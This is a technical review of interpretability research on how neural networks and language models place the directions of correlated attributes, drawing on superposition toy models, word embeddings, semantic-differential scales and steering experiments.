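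The sum of these parts explained about 40% to 60% of the variance, compared with 12% to 42% for a random baseline. These results apply after whitening, and only within the directions that linear classifiers for the attributes used.

The angles were measured in the original coordinates by averaging the absolute values of the cosines. This average was about 0.53 to 0.55 between directions for values of the same attribute, and about 0.09 to 0.12 between directions for different attributes. In an untrained encoder, the average across attributes was 0.32, so training probably moved the directions for different attributes closer to right angles. Random directions in spaces of these sizes would be closer still, averaging only 0.02 to 0.04.

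Part of the gap between 0.53 and 0.09 comes from subtracting the mean, which makes the values of one attribute oblique, as it did with the three languages earlier. Two values end up with an absolute cosine of 1, and three equally spaced values with 0.5. A further test used ImageNet-AO, a set of pictures described by 80 adjectives and 80 nouns. With that many values, the effect is tiny. For one CLIP model, the average absolute cosine was 0.10 between nouns, 0.14 between adjectives and 0.07 between nouns and adjectives, a much smaller gap than the one between 0.53 and 0.09.

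The researchers also trained classifiers on 10% of the combinations and tested them on unseen combinations. In all three main datasets, encoders with a better additive fit tended to have more accurate classifiers, and the untrained encoder did worst on both measures. The relation held for training sets of 0.1% to 99.9% of the combinations, although it flattened where accuracy was near its maximum.

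This is an association across models that differ in many ways. A larger or better-trained encoder could have both a better additive fit and more accurate classifiers without one causing the other. The comparison also concerns additive fit rather than angles, so it does not show that encoders with more orthogonal directions generalise better.

Another of their experiments suggests that generalisation is not the only possible cause. They trained a separate embedding for each combination, together with the classifiers, and used every combination when there were no more than 100,000. This training did not reward success on unseen combinations. The additive model still explained at least 70% of the variance in most cases, and the angles between the directions of different attributes got closer to 90 degrees as the number of attributes grew.

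### Combinations missing from training

If a training set contained only red squares and blue circles, colour and shape would be perfectly correlated, and an encoder could label every image correctly using a single direction for both. Real datasets also lack many combinations. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) found in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* that most adjective-noun pairs they checked were absent from LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned images. Plausible pairs such as "melted apple" were rare or missing.

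Researchers trained image networks from scratch on selected combinations of two attributes. With four colours and four shapes, for example, the training images might pair each colour with only two shapes, leaving out 8 of the 16 combinations. More images of the same combinations did not improve accuracy on the missing ones, but a wider variety of attribute values and combinations did.

When this variety was low, the networks relied on spurious features that failed on new combinations. When it was moderate, their features distinguished the attributes but did not combine additively. The embeddings became additive only when variety was high. Once embeddings are additive, two combinations per attribute value are enough to work out all the others, if the observed combinations link all the values together.

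Missing combinations also weakened the structure in the language simulations by Jiang and colleagues. When some combinations never occurred, the average cosine between output offsets of the same attribute was still 0.951 with 10 attributes and 0.896 with 12. But the average fell to 0.777 and 0.551 between context offsets, and to 0.855 and 0.696 between context and output offsets. The researchers suggest that the models may have needed more training, or that the new zero probabilities misaligned the vectors. In either case, the context and output representations no longer met the orthogonality theorem's requirement that they match closely.

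## Why compression places correlated attributes at oblique angles

In the simulations by Jiang and colleagues, the model had as many dimensions as attributes, so it could place them all at right angles. A language model probably has to store its attributes in superposition, with overlapping directions. The harm from each overlap then depends on how often the two attributes occur together, so correlations can affect the angles.

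### Interference as noise and as evidence

An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into a shorter vector and then reconstructs the input from that vector. In the simplest kind, the input is a list of attribute strengths z1, z2 and so on, and the compressed vector is x = z1·a1 + z2·a2 + .... The network reads each attribute with the same direction that encodes it, so the reading of attribute i is

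ai·x = |ai|²·zi + Σ (ai·aj)·zj

where the sum runs over all the other attributes j. The first term is the attribute's own signal, and the sum is the interference.

Interference from attributes that are independent of attribute i only adds noise to the reading of zi, but interference from correlated attributes is partly evidence about zi and can make the reading more accurate.

For example, take the two attributes from the earlier table, which have values of +1 or -1 and agree in 75% of items, and compress them into a single number. If both have the encoding direction 1/√2, the reading of each attribute is 0.5·z1 + 0.5·z2. When the attributes agree, this is exactly right, and half of the value comes from the other attribute. When they differ, both readings are 0, which is an error of 1 for each. The total squared error is therefore 2·0.25 = 0.5 on average. For any correlation ρ, the three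 obvious ways to use the single number have these errors:

- Both attributes in the same direction: 1 - ρ, or 0.5 here.
- Only one attribute stored: 1.
- The attributes in opposite directions: 1 + ρ, or 1.5 here.

Without any correlation, all three errors would be the same, and sharing a direction would bring no benefit.

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, call interference constructive when it helps reconstruct an attribute. They start from the known result that the best linear autoencoder with m dimensions projects the data onto its m principal directions. If the attributes vary only along those directions, the reconstruction is perfect. Attribute i's own signal then contributes |ai|²·zi to the reconstruction of its value zi, and interference supplies the remaining (1 - |ai|²)·zi.

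Suppose that 12 attributes follow the seasons, so that the strength of attribute k is cos(θ - 30°·k), where θ is the time of year expressed as an angle. Two dimensions are enough to reconstruct all 12. The attributes' directions are spaced 30 degrees apart around a circle, and each has a squared length of 1/6. An attribute's own signal provides one sixth of its reading, and the other 11 attributes provide the remaining five sixths.

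If all times of year are equally common, the compressed vectors vary equally in both dimensions, so the cosine between any two of these directions equals the correlation between their attributes. The pair of attributes above, by contrast, had a correlation of 0.5 but a cosine of 1, because they shared the best single direction for both.

### Filtering interference between sparse attributes

Interference from uncorrelated attributes is noise, but a network can filter out much of it if the attributes are sparse (each is absent from most items). *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) demonstrated this with small autoencoders and artificial data. Each attribute was zero in most items and had a random strength between 0 and 1 in the rest. The autoencoder added a learned constant, the bias, to each reading and then replaced any negative result with zero, an operation called ReLU.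 When an attribute is absent, ReLU removes negative interference from its reading, and a negative bias lets ReLU remove small positive interference too.

With 20 attributes and five dimensions, an autoencoder without ReLU stored the five attributes that counted most in the training error and dropped the rest. With ReLU and sparse attributes, it stored more than five. The extra attributes first appeared in pairs with opposite directions. As the attributes became sparser, they formed other arrangements, such as triangles and pentagons.

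In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) analyze the smallest case, in which two independent attributes are each present (1) with probability p and otherwise absent (0). The network stores both in a single number, x = z1 - z2, and reads them back as ReLU(x) and ReLU(-x). Both readings are correct unless both attributes are present, in which case the attributes cancel and the network reads both as absent. The total squared error is 2p², compared with p if the network stores one attribute and always reads the other as absent. For p = 5%, these errors are 0.005 and 0.05. Without ReLU, no linear readout of x can explain more than half of the variance of either attribute, however sparse the attributes are.

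The same calculation works for dependent attributes. If both are present in a share q of items, opposite directions have an error of 2q. A shared direction, with readings of 0.5·z1 + 0.5·z2, has an error of p - q. For p = 5%:

| Items with both attributes | Opposite directions | Same direction | Only one stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (mutually exclusive) | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.25% (independent) | 0.005 | 0.0475 | 0.05 |
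| 4% (usually together) | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

A shared direction becomes better than opposite directions once the two attributes appear together in more than 1.7% of items, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.3. With a second dimension, orthogonal directions would have no error in any row.

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) calls interference between directions alternating when only one attribute is present and simultaneous when both are. ReLU can correct alternating interference, but it cannot recover two attributes that have cancelled each other. For independent attributes that each occur in 5% of items, alternating interference occurs in 9.5% of items and simultaneous interference in only 0.25%, so sparse attributes can overlap with little harm.

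### Correlated attributes in the 2022 models

Elhage and colleagues also trained autoencoders on sets of attributes that always occurred together, though with unrelated strengths, and on sets that never did. The angles depended on the amount of space:

- With two pairs of co-occurring attributes in two dimensions, the attributes in each pair were at right angles, so that only attributes from different pairs overlapped.
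- With two pairs of mutually exclusive attributes in two dimensions, the attributes in each pair had opposite directions.
- With three pairs of co-occurring attributes in two dimensions, the directions formed a hexagon in which the attributes of each pair were side by side.
- With two sets of ten co-occurring attributes in ten dimensions, the directions within each set were nearly orthogonal.

In these results, attributes that always occurred together became oblique only when there was too little room for right angles. When there was enough room, they were at right angles despite their correlation, because any overlap would have caused interference every time they appeared. In the experiment with three pairs, the two attributes of a pair could also merge into a single direction that represented their sum. All three pairs had merged by the time each attribute was present in about a quarter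 of items.

Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear" what would generalise from these models to real networks. One limitation that Prieto and colleagues identify is that the correlations in the data existed only within small, separate sets, so compressing a pair into a shared direction made its two attributes indistinguishable. In text, each word is correlated with many others, so a few shared dimensions can hold a lot of information about each word.

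### Three arrangements of the same twelve attributes

To isolate the effect of space, Prieto and colleagues generated artificial data with 12 attributes that stand for the months. For each item, they picked a time of year and made nearby months likely to be present and distant months unlikely. They then trained ReLU autoencoders with different numbers of dimensions on the same data:

- With fewer than six dimensions, the directions followed the circular pattern of the correlations, as in a linear autoencoder.
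- With six to ten dimensions, they formed opposite pairs.
- With 12 dimensions, they were all at right angles.

Six dimensions are just enough to give each of the six opposite pairs its own dimension. Months half a year apart rarely occur together, so ReLU can filter out almost all the interference within a pair. The next table shows the angles in an ideal version of each arrangement. The correlations are approximate and follow from the default settings that Prieto and colleagues list for data of this kind.

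| Months apart | Correlation | Angle in 2 dimensions | Angle in 6 dimensions | Angle in 12 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 30° | 90° | 90° |
| 3 | 0 | 90° | 90° | 90° |
| 6 | -0.5 | 180° | 180° | 90° |

The same correlations thus produced different angles. Neighbouring months were oblique only when dimensions were scarce, so anyone who measured the angles in six dimensions might wrongly conclude that the months were unrelated. Shi and colleagues conclude from research on toy models that the arrangement depends on the distribution of the attributes and the training objective, as well as on correlation.

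### The weight cost of each arrangement

Weight decay also affects the arrangement, because it penalises the sum of the squared lengths of all the directions. Prieto and colleagues show that this sum differs greatly between the two strategies.

If a network treats interference as noise, nearly all of each attribute's value has to come from its own signal. Each squared length |ai|² must then be about 1, so the squared lengths add up to about d, the number of attributes. If the network instead projects the attributes onto m shared dimensions, the squared lengths add up to m. In the seasonal example, the 12 squared lengths are 1/6 each and add up to 2, while directions of length one would give a sum of 12. For 10,000 words in 200 dimensions, the sum would be 200 with projection and about 10,000 if interference is treated as noise.

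Weight decay therefore pushes a network towards shared, oblique directions even if the network could filter out the interference. These sums describe two ideal solutions, which a trained network can combine. For example, correlated attributes can share dimensions while ReLU and a negative bias remove the remaining errors. Prieto and colleagues do not have a complete theory of when each strategy dominates.

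### Word occurrences in Wikipedia

Prieto and colleagues then used real text, treating the presence of each word as an attribute. They took WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and kept the 10,000 most frequent words after excluding very common ones such as prepositions. They turned each passage of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs into a list of 10,000 zeros and ones recording which words occurred. They trained ReLU autoencoders on about 1.6 million passages and tested them on another 180,000. The correlations in this setting are realistic, and the researchers know every attribute and its encoding direction, unlike in a language model.

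The names of the months had cyclic correlations. January, for instance, occurred with February and December more often than with August. In an autoencoder with 1,000 dimensions, no two of the 12 month vectors were exactly orthogonal, and their first two principal components placed the months in order around a circle. A linear readout recovered which months were present with an R² of 0.98, where 1 is perfect recovery and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

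The circle shows that the angles follow the correlations, but the angles could still all be close to 90 degrees. If neighbouring months were 85 degrees apart and opposite months 96 degrees apart, with the other angles in between, the first two principal components would still show a perfect circle. The R² of 0.98 also suggests that the months differ in many other dimensions, since a flat circle could hardly store 12 separate yes-or-no values so accurately. Circles can also form without correlations, as they do in networks that learn modular addition from uncorrelated inputs.

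Words related to the Beatles provide more direct evidence of constructive interference. The autoencoder barely reconstructed "Beatles" or a band member's surname when it was the only word in the input, but it reconstructed the same words with an R² above 0.5 in real passages. Context improved the reconstruction of "Beatles" in 81% of the test passages that contained it. If interference were only noise, a word would be easiest to reconstruct on its own.

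A simple example shows how context can help without causing false alarms. Suppose a word's own signal is 0.6, its bias is -0.5, and related words in the passage add 0.5:

| Input | Reading |
|---|---|
| The word alone | 0.6 - 0.5 = 0.1 |
| The word and related words | 0.6 + 0.5 - 0.5 = 0.6 |
| Related words without the word | 0.5 - 0.5 = 0 |

The related words cancel the bias, so the word's own signal affects its reading. But in any one context, the word's presence can raise that reading by at most its own signal, here 0.6.

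"Christmas" behaved similarly. Its reading was only 0.2 when it was the only word present, and adding "December" raised it. A passage that listed all 12 months did not produce a false reading of "Christmas", because the months' contributions nearly cancelled, as they would for vectors spread evenly around a circle.

Costa and Tolooshams caution that positive interference is not necessarily beneficial. It means that two contributions reinforce each other, which may not make the reconstruction more accurate. The Beatles test avoids this problem by comparing the accuracy of the readings with and without context.

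Another of Costa and Tolooshams's results helps explain why the word autoencoders could keep oblique directions. In their tied sparse autoencoder, which had no bias and used vectors of length one, latents that were often active together were nearly orthogonal. When they added a bias or let the lengths of the encoder vectors vary, some pairs of these latents had positive cosines. The learned biases closely matched the values that would cancel the average interference. The word autoencoders were also tied, but they had biases, and their directions could be any length.

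### Frequent words, rare words and weight decay

In an autoencoder with 800 dimensions, Prieto and colleagues counted the words that a readout could recover with an R² of at least 0.5. A linear readout was enough for the 522 most frequent words, while 4,073 others required a non-linear one. The remaining words, about 5,400, did not reach the threshold.

The 4,595 recoverable words far outnumber the 800 dimensions, so the autoencoder clearly used superposition. The 522 linearly recoverable words are weaker evidence for constructive interference, because 800 dimensions are enough for each of them to have its own. Prieto and colleagues say that these words are in linear superposition, but their definition requires only that each word's direction have a nonzero dot product with another word's direction, which is true of almost any trained network.

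As the number of dimensions grew, the months became nearly orthogonal while the first ten Roman numerals were still in an ordered, oblique arrangement. Prieto and colleagues attribute this difference to frequency, since months are more common and get more of the available capacity. The angle between two words therefore depends on how common they are as well as how strongly they are correlated.

With 200 dimensions, related words formed clusters such as sports, verbs and proper names, and the science cluster had separate areas for medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions but reappeared when the researchers added weight decay, as expected from the argument about penalizing large weights. These clusters appeared in two-dimensional maps made with UMAP, which keeps similar vectors close together but distorts larger distances. Two other mapping methods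 also showed clusters, but none of the maps measures the angles between vectors.

Even words that the autoencoder reconstructed poorly, with an R² below 0.3, appeared in sensible clusters. An oblique direction can therefore indicate what kind of word is likely in a passage without accurately recording whether a particular word is there. A word's meaningful position on a map is thus not evidence that a model represents the word well.

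The same words in the same articles can be more or less correlated depending on how the researchers divide the text into passages. With longer passages, fewer principal components accounted for 95% of the variance, and a linear readout could reproduce more of the autoencoder's output.

### Consistency across training runs

If correlations influence angles, networks that start from different random weights should arrive at similar angles when the data are correlated. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this with small networks that had to identify which of several classes had the most evidence in the input. The networks had fewer dimensions than classes. There were three kinds of data:

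- Uncorrelated: the evidence for each class appeared independently.
- Paired: the evidence for each class appeared together with that for one other class.
- Globally correlated: the classes formed a cycle, and evidence for neighbouring classes tended to appear together.

They trained ten networks on each kind and compared all 45 pairs of networks. For each network, they listed the cosines between the directions of every two classes, and they measured similarity by the correlation between two networks' lists:

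| Classes and dimensions | Uncorrelated | Paired | Globally correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 classes, 2 dimensions | 0.18 | 0.47 | 0.92 |
| 30 classes, 10 dimensions | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.88 |
| 90 classes, 30 dimensions | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.80 |

Global correlations determined the order of the classes around the cycle. Pairing made the two classes in each pair orthogonal, as in the 2022 models, but didn't constrain the other angles. This probably explains why pairing had a smaller effect when there were more classes. With six classes, 3 of the 15 angles are between paired classes, but with 90 classes only 45 of 4,005 are.

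The results show that training can produce a narrower range of angles when the data are correlated. This is not evidence that the angles measure the correlations, because the paired classes were strongly correlated and still ended up at right angles.

### From word counts to language models

An autoencoder of word occurrences learns to reproduce its input, while a language model predicts what comes next. Unlike a language model, the autoencoder also ignores word order, has individual words that are either present or absent as its attributes, and uses the same vector to encode and read each attribute.

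To test a setup closer to a language model, Prieto and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on WikiText-103. The transformer also produced clusters and a circle of months. But its task was to identify which words had already appeared in the text, so the experiment does not show that predicting the next word has the same effect.

The difference in task matters because it determines what happens when there is plenty of space. An autoencoder with enough dimensions places all words at right angles, whatever their correlations. Word vectors like those of 2013 behave differently, as Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain. Let P be the probability that two words occur near each other, and Q the probability if they occurred independently. Training makes the dot product of the two words' vectors approximate

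(P - Q) / ((P + Q)/2)

This is zero for words that occur together as often as chance predicts, 0.67 for words that do so twice as often, and -0.67 for words that do so half as often. More dimensions make the match closer, provided that some set of vectors can have all the required dot products. In this kind of model, training fits the dot products to the words' associations, so independent words have orthogonal vectors and associated words have oblique ones, even without compression.

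Karkada and colleagues found that how often two months occur together in text depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. From this they derived that the months' vectors should form a circle with smaller ripples, which closely matched both word vectors trained on Wikipedia and the internal vectors of a large language model. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, repeated the calculation for word vectors using 17 million words of Wikipedia. In the first four principal components, the predicted and actual month vectors had an average cosine of 0.96, compared with 0.35 when they shuffled the month names. They suggest that the same rule may describe language models but do not prove it.

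Word statistics can predict the angles in a language model, but this match doesn't show whether compression, weight decay or the prediction task produces them. One experiment by Karkada and colleagues shows an effect of compression in word vectors. They deleted every sentence that mentioned two months, which removed the direct evidence that January is closer to February than to August. The months still formed a circle in embeddings of moderate size, because many other words also vary with the season and so occur more often with some months than with others. An embedding with few dimensions captures such widespread patterns first, while one with enough dimensions would also have to fit the altered counts for the months themselves.

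## Correlated scales of meaning in language-model embeddings

The months of the year form a cycle in both text statistics and embeddings. Scales defined by pairs of opposites, such as kind and cruel or strong and weak, correlate with each other in a less obvious pattern, which psychologists measured in people long before language models existed.

### The semantic differential

In the 1950s the psychologist Charles Osgood developed the semantic differential, a questionnaire in which people rate words on scales between two opposites. Osgood (1957), in *The Measurement of Meaning*, a book written with George Suci and Percy Tannenbaum, had 100 students rate 20 concepts, such as lady, boulder and tornado, on 50 seven-point scales. Factor analysis found three main factors behind the ratings:

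- Evaluation explained 33.8% of the variance, with large weights for scales such as good-bad and kind-cruel.
- Potency explained 7.6%, with large weights for strong-weak and large-small.
- Activity explained 6.2%, with large weights for fast-slow and active-passive.

Osgood used an orthogonal rotation, which kept the factors uncorrelated, but the scales themselves were often strongly correlated. When factors are uncorrelated, each one adds the product of two scales' weights on it to the correlation between those scales. Good-bad had a weight of 0.88 on evaluation and kind-cruel had 0.82, so evaluation alone adds 0.88·0.82 = 0.72 to their correlation. Osgood found few scales unrelated to evaluation. Even brave-cowardly had a larger weight on evaluation (0.66) than on potency (0.44).

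The size of the evaluation factor depends partly on the choice of scales. Osgood took most of his scales from the adjectives students produced most often, and nearly half of these adjectives expressed approval or disapproval.

Later researchers often asked people to rate words directly on the three factors, renamed valence (evaluation), dominance (potency) and arousal (activity). These ratings were correlated. In *Ousiometrics*, Dodds, Alshaabi and colleagues (2026) analysed ratings of about 20,000 English words and found a correlation of 0.49 between valence and dominance. They replaced the three scales with uncorrelated axes named goodness (55.6% of the variance), aggression (35.3%) and structure (9.1%).

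Dodds and colleagues then rotated the first two axes by 45 degrees to get power and danger, which better fit how often people use words in real texts. The power and danger axes are at right angles, but scores on them have a correlation of (35.3 - 55.6)/(35.3 + 55.6) = -0.22, because words vary more in goodness than in aggression. Orthogonal axes can therefore have correlated scores in human ratings, as they can in embeddings.

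### Angles between scales in input embeddings

Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline tested in 2025 whether the angles between such scales in language models match the correlations in human ratings. They used a survey in which 1,750 people in the United States rated 360 words, with an average of 24 ratings for each word on each scale. Kozlowski and colleagues kept the 301 words that were single tokens in the models and 28 of the 40 scales, leaving out scales that were too similar to others, were too noisy or had too few suitable antonyms.

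They then measured each scale in the models' input embeddings:

1. They chose ten pairs of antonyms for the scale, such as good and bad or great and awful.
2. They subtracted the embeddings in each pair, scaled the differences to length one and averaged them to get the scale's direction.
3. They scored each of the 301 words by the cosine between its embedding and this direction.

The main tests used three Gemma 3 models from Google, with 1, 12 and 27 billion parameters. The table shows how well the models matched the survey. The last three rows are for the 12-billion-parameter model.

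| Measure in the model | Measure in the survey | Correlation between the two |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of words on a scale | Average ratings on that scale | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| Correlations between scales over the 301 words | Correlations between scales | 0.82 |
| Correlations between scales over the full vocabulary | Correlations between scales | 0.73 |
| Cosines between the scales' directions | Correlations between scales | 0.76 |

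Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with up to 72 billion parameters gave similar but somewhat weaker results.

The first three principal components accounted for 40% to 55% of the variance in the words' scores, compared with the 11% expected if the 28 scales had been uncorrelated and equally variable. In all three Gemma models, the first component was clearly evaluation and the third was roughly activity. The second was close to vibrancy, rather than potency, and its main scales were blank-colorful and bland-savory.

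The cosines followed the same pattern as the human correlations but were much smaller. Many were below 0.05, and many others were between 0.1 and 0.3. The figure of 0.76 measures only whether pairs of scales that are more correlated in the survey also tend to have higher cosines in the model. It would be 1 even if every cosine were exactly a fifth of the survey correlation, so one can't read the strength of a human association directly from an angle.

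Two scales can have a small cosine but a larger correlation. Suppose a model has three orthogonal directions, one for general goodness, one for what is specific to kindness and one for what is specific to beauty. Let the kind-cruel direction be (1, 2, 0) and the beautiful-ugly direction be (1, 0, 2). Their dot product is 1 and each has a squared length of 5, so their cosine is 0.2. But if words have a variance of 4 in goodness and 1 in each of the other two coordinates, the covariance of the two scores is 4 and each score has a variance of 8, so their correlation is 0.5. Errors in directions estimated from only ten pairs of words would also reduce the cosines.

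These results do not establish how the models encode the scales. "Kind" and "cruel" differ in general goodness as well as kindness, so the difference between their embeddings includes both. "Beautiful" and "ugly" also differ in general goodness, so the kind-cruel and beautiful-ugly directions can be oblique even if the model encodes goodness, kindness and beauty at right angles to one another. Similarly, Osgood's scales were correlated even though the factors they combined were not.

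### Moving "winter" along a scale

Kozlowski and colleagues also tested whether the overlap between directions affects what a model writes. In their example, they moved the embedding of "winter" towards "beautiful" and away from "ugly", then asked the model whether it associated winter more with "kind" or "cruel". The move also made the model more likely to choose "kind".

To each word's embedding, they added a vector in a scale's direction, 0.35 times as long as the embedding, then rescaled the result to the embedding's original length. They measured the probability of one antonym relative to the other, averaged over ten pairs and both orders of the answers. They repeated this for every combination of a scale to move along and a scale to ask about.

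The effect on the other scale was roughly proportional to the cosine between the two directions. For the most closely aligned scales in the smallest Gemma model, the shift in answers averaged about 10 percentage points. The effects were smaller in the two larger models but still clearly followed the cosines.

This result follows partly from arithmetic. If two directions have a cosine of 0.3, adding 0.35 of one raises the dot product with the other by 0.35·0.3, or about 0.1, before the rescaling. This does not guarantee that the model's answers will change, because the embedding passes through every layer before the model answers. The experiment shows that the overlap still affects the answers after this processing. It does not show whether beauty and kindness themselves overlap or only share a component of goodness, since moving "winter" along the beautiful-ugly direction would also make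 it better in general.

### Inner layers

In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) repeated the study in the inner layers of Llama 3 and Qwen3 models. They no longer needed words to be single tokens, so they could use all 360 words, along with 32 scales. They computed each word's vector by averaging the model's internal vectors across four prompts, such as "Tell me about" followed by the word.

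Word scores correlated with human ratings at more than 0.3 on the weakest scale and more than 0.8 on the strongest. The cosines between the scales' directions again followed the correlations in the survey. Three principal components contained more than 45% of the variance of the directions in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and more than 33% in a 70-billion-parameter one, compared with 9% for orthogonal directions. Even modest cosines can produce a large component. If all 32 directions had length one and a cosine of 0.2 with each other, the first component would contain (1 + 31·0.2)/32, or 22.5%, of their total squared length.

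Steering in the inner layers also affected other scales in proportion to the cosine, but much less in the 70-billion-parameter model than in the smaller one. The larger model's answers on the steered scale also changed much less, so the weaker effect on other scales is not evidence that this model keeps the scales more separate. Kozlowski and Boutyline conclude that the larger model is more resistant to steering in general.

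Studies of emotions have found a similar leading component. Hollowell (2026), in *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning*, computed contrast directions for 171 emotions in six Gemma 2 models, using short stories about each emotion. The table shows how well two measures matched human ratings of 45 of the emotions:

| Human rating | Correlation in the input embeddings | Correlation in an inner layer |
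|---|---|---|
| Valence | 0.48 to 0.51 | 0.71 to 0.78 |
| Arousal | 0.12 to 0.18 | 0.36 to 0.67 |

The inner-layer figures use the first principal component for valence and the second for arousal. Principal components are orthogonal by construction, so the right angle between them doesn't show whether the models encode valence and arousal independently. In models that process both images and text, *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* found a median correlation of 0.90 between the first component and human valence, but a much less consistent match for arousal. The 2026 study used only six emotions, so a high correlation could arise by chance more easily than with Hollowell's 45.

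### Measurements that point the other way

*Emo-H2A* (2026), a study of how to control a robot's face with a language model, describes valence, arousal and dominance as nearly orthogonal. The researchers derived the directions from 50 English words at the extremes of the three scales. The largest absolute cosine between any two directions was 0.19 in a small Qwen2.5 model and 0.16 in Llama 3.2 3B. When they used Chinese words instead, these values rose to 0.22 and 0.28, respectively.

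These values are similar to the cosines of 0.1 to 0.3 that Kozlowski and colleagues call substantial, so much of the disagreement is about which baseline to use. A cosine of 0.16 is small compared with the human correlation of 0.49 between valence and dominance, but large compared with the cosines between evenly spread random directions, which have a standard deviation of 0.018 in the 3,072 dimensions of Llama 3.2 3B.

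The method used to estimate directions can affect the cosines between them more than the choice of model does. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) compared directions for four human values in one Llama 3.1 model, using the same 1,255 questions about climate. The directions for different values had cosines of 0.70 to 0.85 when estimated with three contrast methods, but below 0.20 when estimated with linear probes.

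One of the contrast methods subtracted the model's average vector under a neutral prompt from its average vector under a prompt to adopt a value. The resulting directions all subtract the same vector, just as the earlier language directions both subtracted French, so they can have a cosine of 0.5 even if the original vectors are all orthogonal. High cosines between them therefore do not prove that the values are related.

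The angle can also depend on the layer. *ORBIT* (2026) reports that the directions for the same two attributes can be nearly orthogonal in one layer of a model and strongly opposed in another. A match with human correlations in one layer may therefore not hold in others.

### Are oblique angles errors or part of the meaning?

Researchers disagree about what to do with oblique directions. Some consider the overlap an error because steering one attribute also changes unrelated ones. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* calls the overlap undesirable for this reason, and cites an experiment in which steering a model towards positive sentiment made it refuse fewer harmful requests. Superposition also supports this view, since it can make the directions of unrelated attributes overlap. However, the paper accepts that some overlap may be inherent, for instance between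 sentiment and toxicity, because toxic text is usually negative.

Kozlowski and colleagues argue that much of the overlap is part of the meaning. Random overlap would not match the correlations in a survey, and people tend to consider soft things kind and strong things big. They also cite Hinton and colleagues' argument about generalisation, and expect forcing the directions apart to make the model's concepts less like human ones.

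Kozlowski and colleagues tested whether the overlap between scales carries meaning by whitening the embeddings, which gives them equal variance in every direction. The average correlation between the words' scores and the human ratings fell by about 20%. They conclude that whitening removed shared variance that people use in their judgments. But whitening also amplifies directions that contain mostly noise, which could reduce the correlation even if the overlap had no meaning. A fairer test would remove the overlap and leave the other directions unchanged.

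Other tests of whitening have had mixed results. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026) compared the cosines between words with human ratings of how similar or related the words are. Whitening improved the match in three older language models, GPT-2, RoBERTa and BERT, with gains of 0.054 to 0.191 in RoBERTa and BERT. It made little difference to word2vec (2013), whose variance was already fairly even. For whole sentences, the match did not change in RoBERTa and fell by 0.055 in BERT. *Whitening Not Recommended for Classification Tasks in LLMs* (2024) likewise found that whitening generally did not help sentence embeddings from models already fine-tuned to compare sentences. The 20% loss is therefore not a general effect of whitening, which can help when a few dominant directions hide differences in meaning.

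An experiment on personality offers more direct evidence that some overlap is useful. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) forced the directions of five traits, including agreeableness and openness, to be orthogonal. Steering then became much less effective, so the researchers removed the overlap only between traits whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.5. They suggest that the traits share a component needed for coherent writing. However, making a direction orthogonal to four others can remove much of the trait's own signal, which would be a simpler explanation for the weaker steering.

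An overlap can also be meaningful but unwanted. Joseph and Morgan (2020) compared older word embeddings with surveys of beliefs about kinds of people on 17 dimensions. The biases in the embeddings matched the surveys well on average, though much better for gender than for race. A survey can test whether an angle matches human associations, but whether to keep the angle depends on the use. For example, an oblique angle between gender and a profession may accurately reflect what people write and believe, but someone using the model to assess job applicants would still want to remove its effect.

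Making two directions orthogonal does not always stop one behaviour from affecting another. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) removed the part of one behaviour's direction that lay along another's, in every layer. Steering with the remainder still produced the second behaviour, at rates of up to 80%. The cosine between two directions therefore predicts only some of the side effects of steering.

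## Changing one attribute while holding a correlated one fixed

Steering a model along one scale of meaning also shifts its answers on other scales, roughly in proportion to the cosines between their directions. The standard remedy is to first subtract from the steering direction its projection onto the direction of the attribute that should stay fixed.

### Subtracting a projection

Let u = (1, 0) and w = (0.6, 0.8) be the directions of two attributes. Both have length one and their dot product is 0.6, so the projection of u on w is 0.6·w = (0.36, 0.48). Subtracting it gives

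u - 0.6·w = (0.64, -0.48)

This vector is orthogonal to w, since 0.64·0.6 - 0.48·0.8 = 0. Its length is 0.8 and its cosine with u is 0.64/0.8 = 0.8, so the correction rotates the direction by about 37 degrees. If u and w have cosine c, the corrected direction has cosine √(1 - c²) with u. At c = 0.95 this is only 0.31, so the correction removes most of the original direction.

The result depends on which attribute we hold fixed. To change the second attribute and hold the first fixed, we would add w - 0.6·u = (0, 0.8). The two corrected directions have a cosine of -0.6, because each is orthogonal only to the other's original direction. Subtracting the second corrected direction from the first gives (0.64, -1.28), which is 1.6·(u - w). Raising one attribute and lowering the other by equal steps therefore moves the embedding in the same direction with or without the correction.

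The result also depends on how the model reads the attributes. It might read them with u and w themselves, or u and w might be encoding directions that the model reads with their dual basis, (1, -0.75) and (0, 1.25):

| Readouts | Vector added | Change in first attribute | Change in second attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| u and w | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.6 |
| u and w | (0.64, -0.48) | 0.64 | 0 |
| Dual basis | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
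| Dual basis | (0.64, -0.48) | 1 | -0.6 |

With the dual basis, the original direction has no side effect, but the correction creates one. The added vector should be orthogonal to the protected attribute's readout, not to its encoding or contrast direction.

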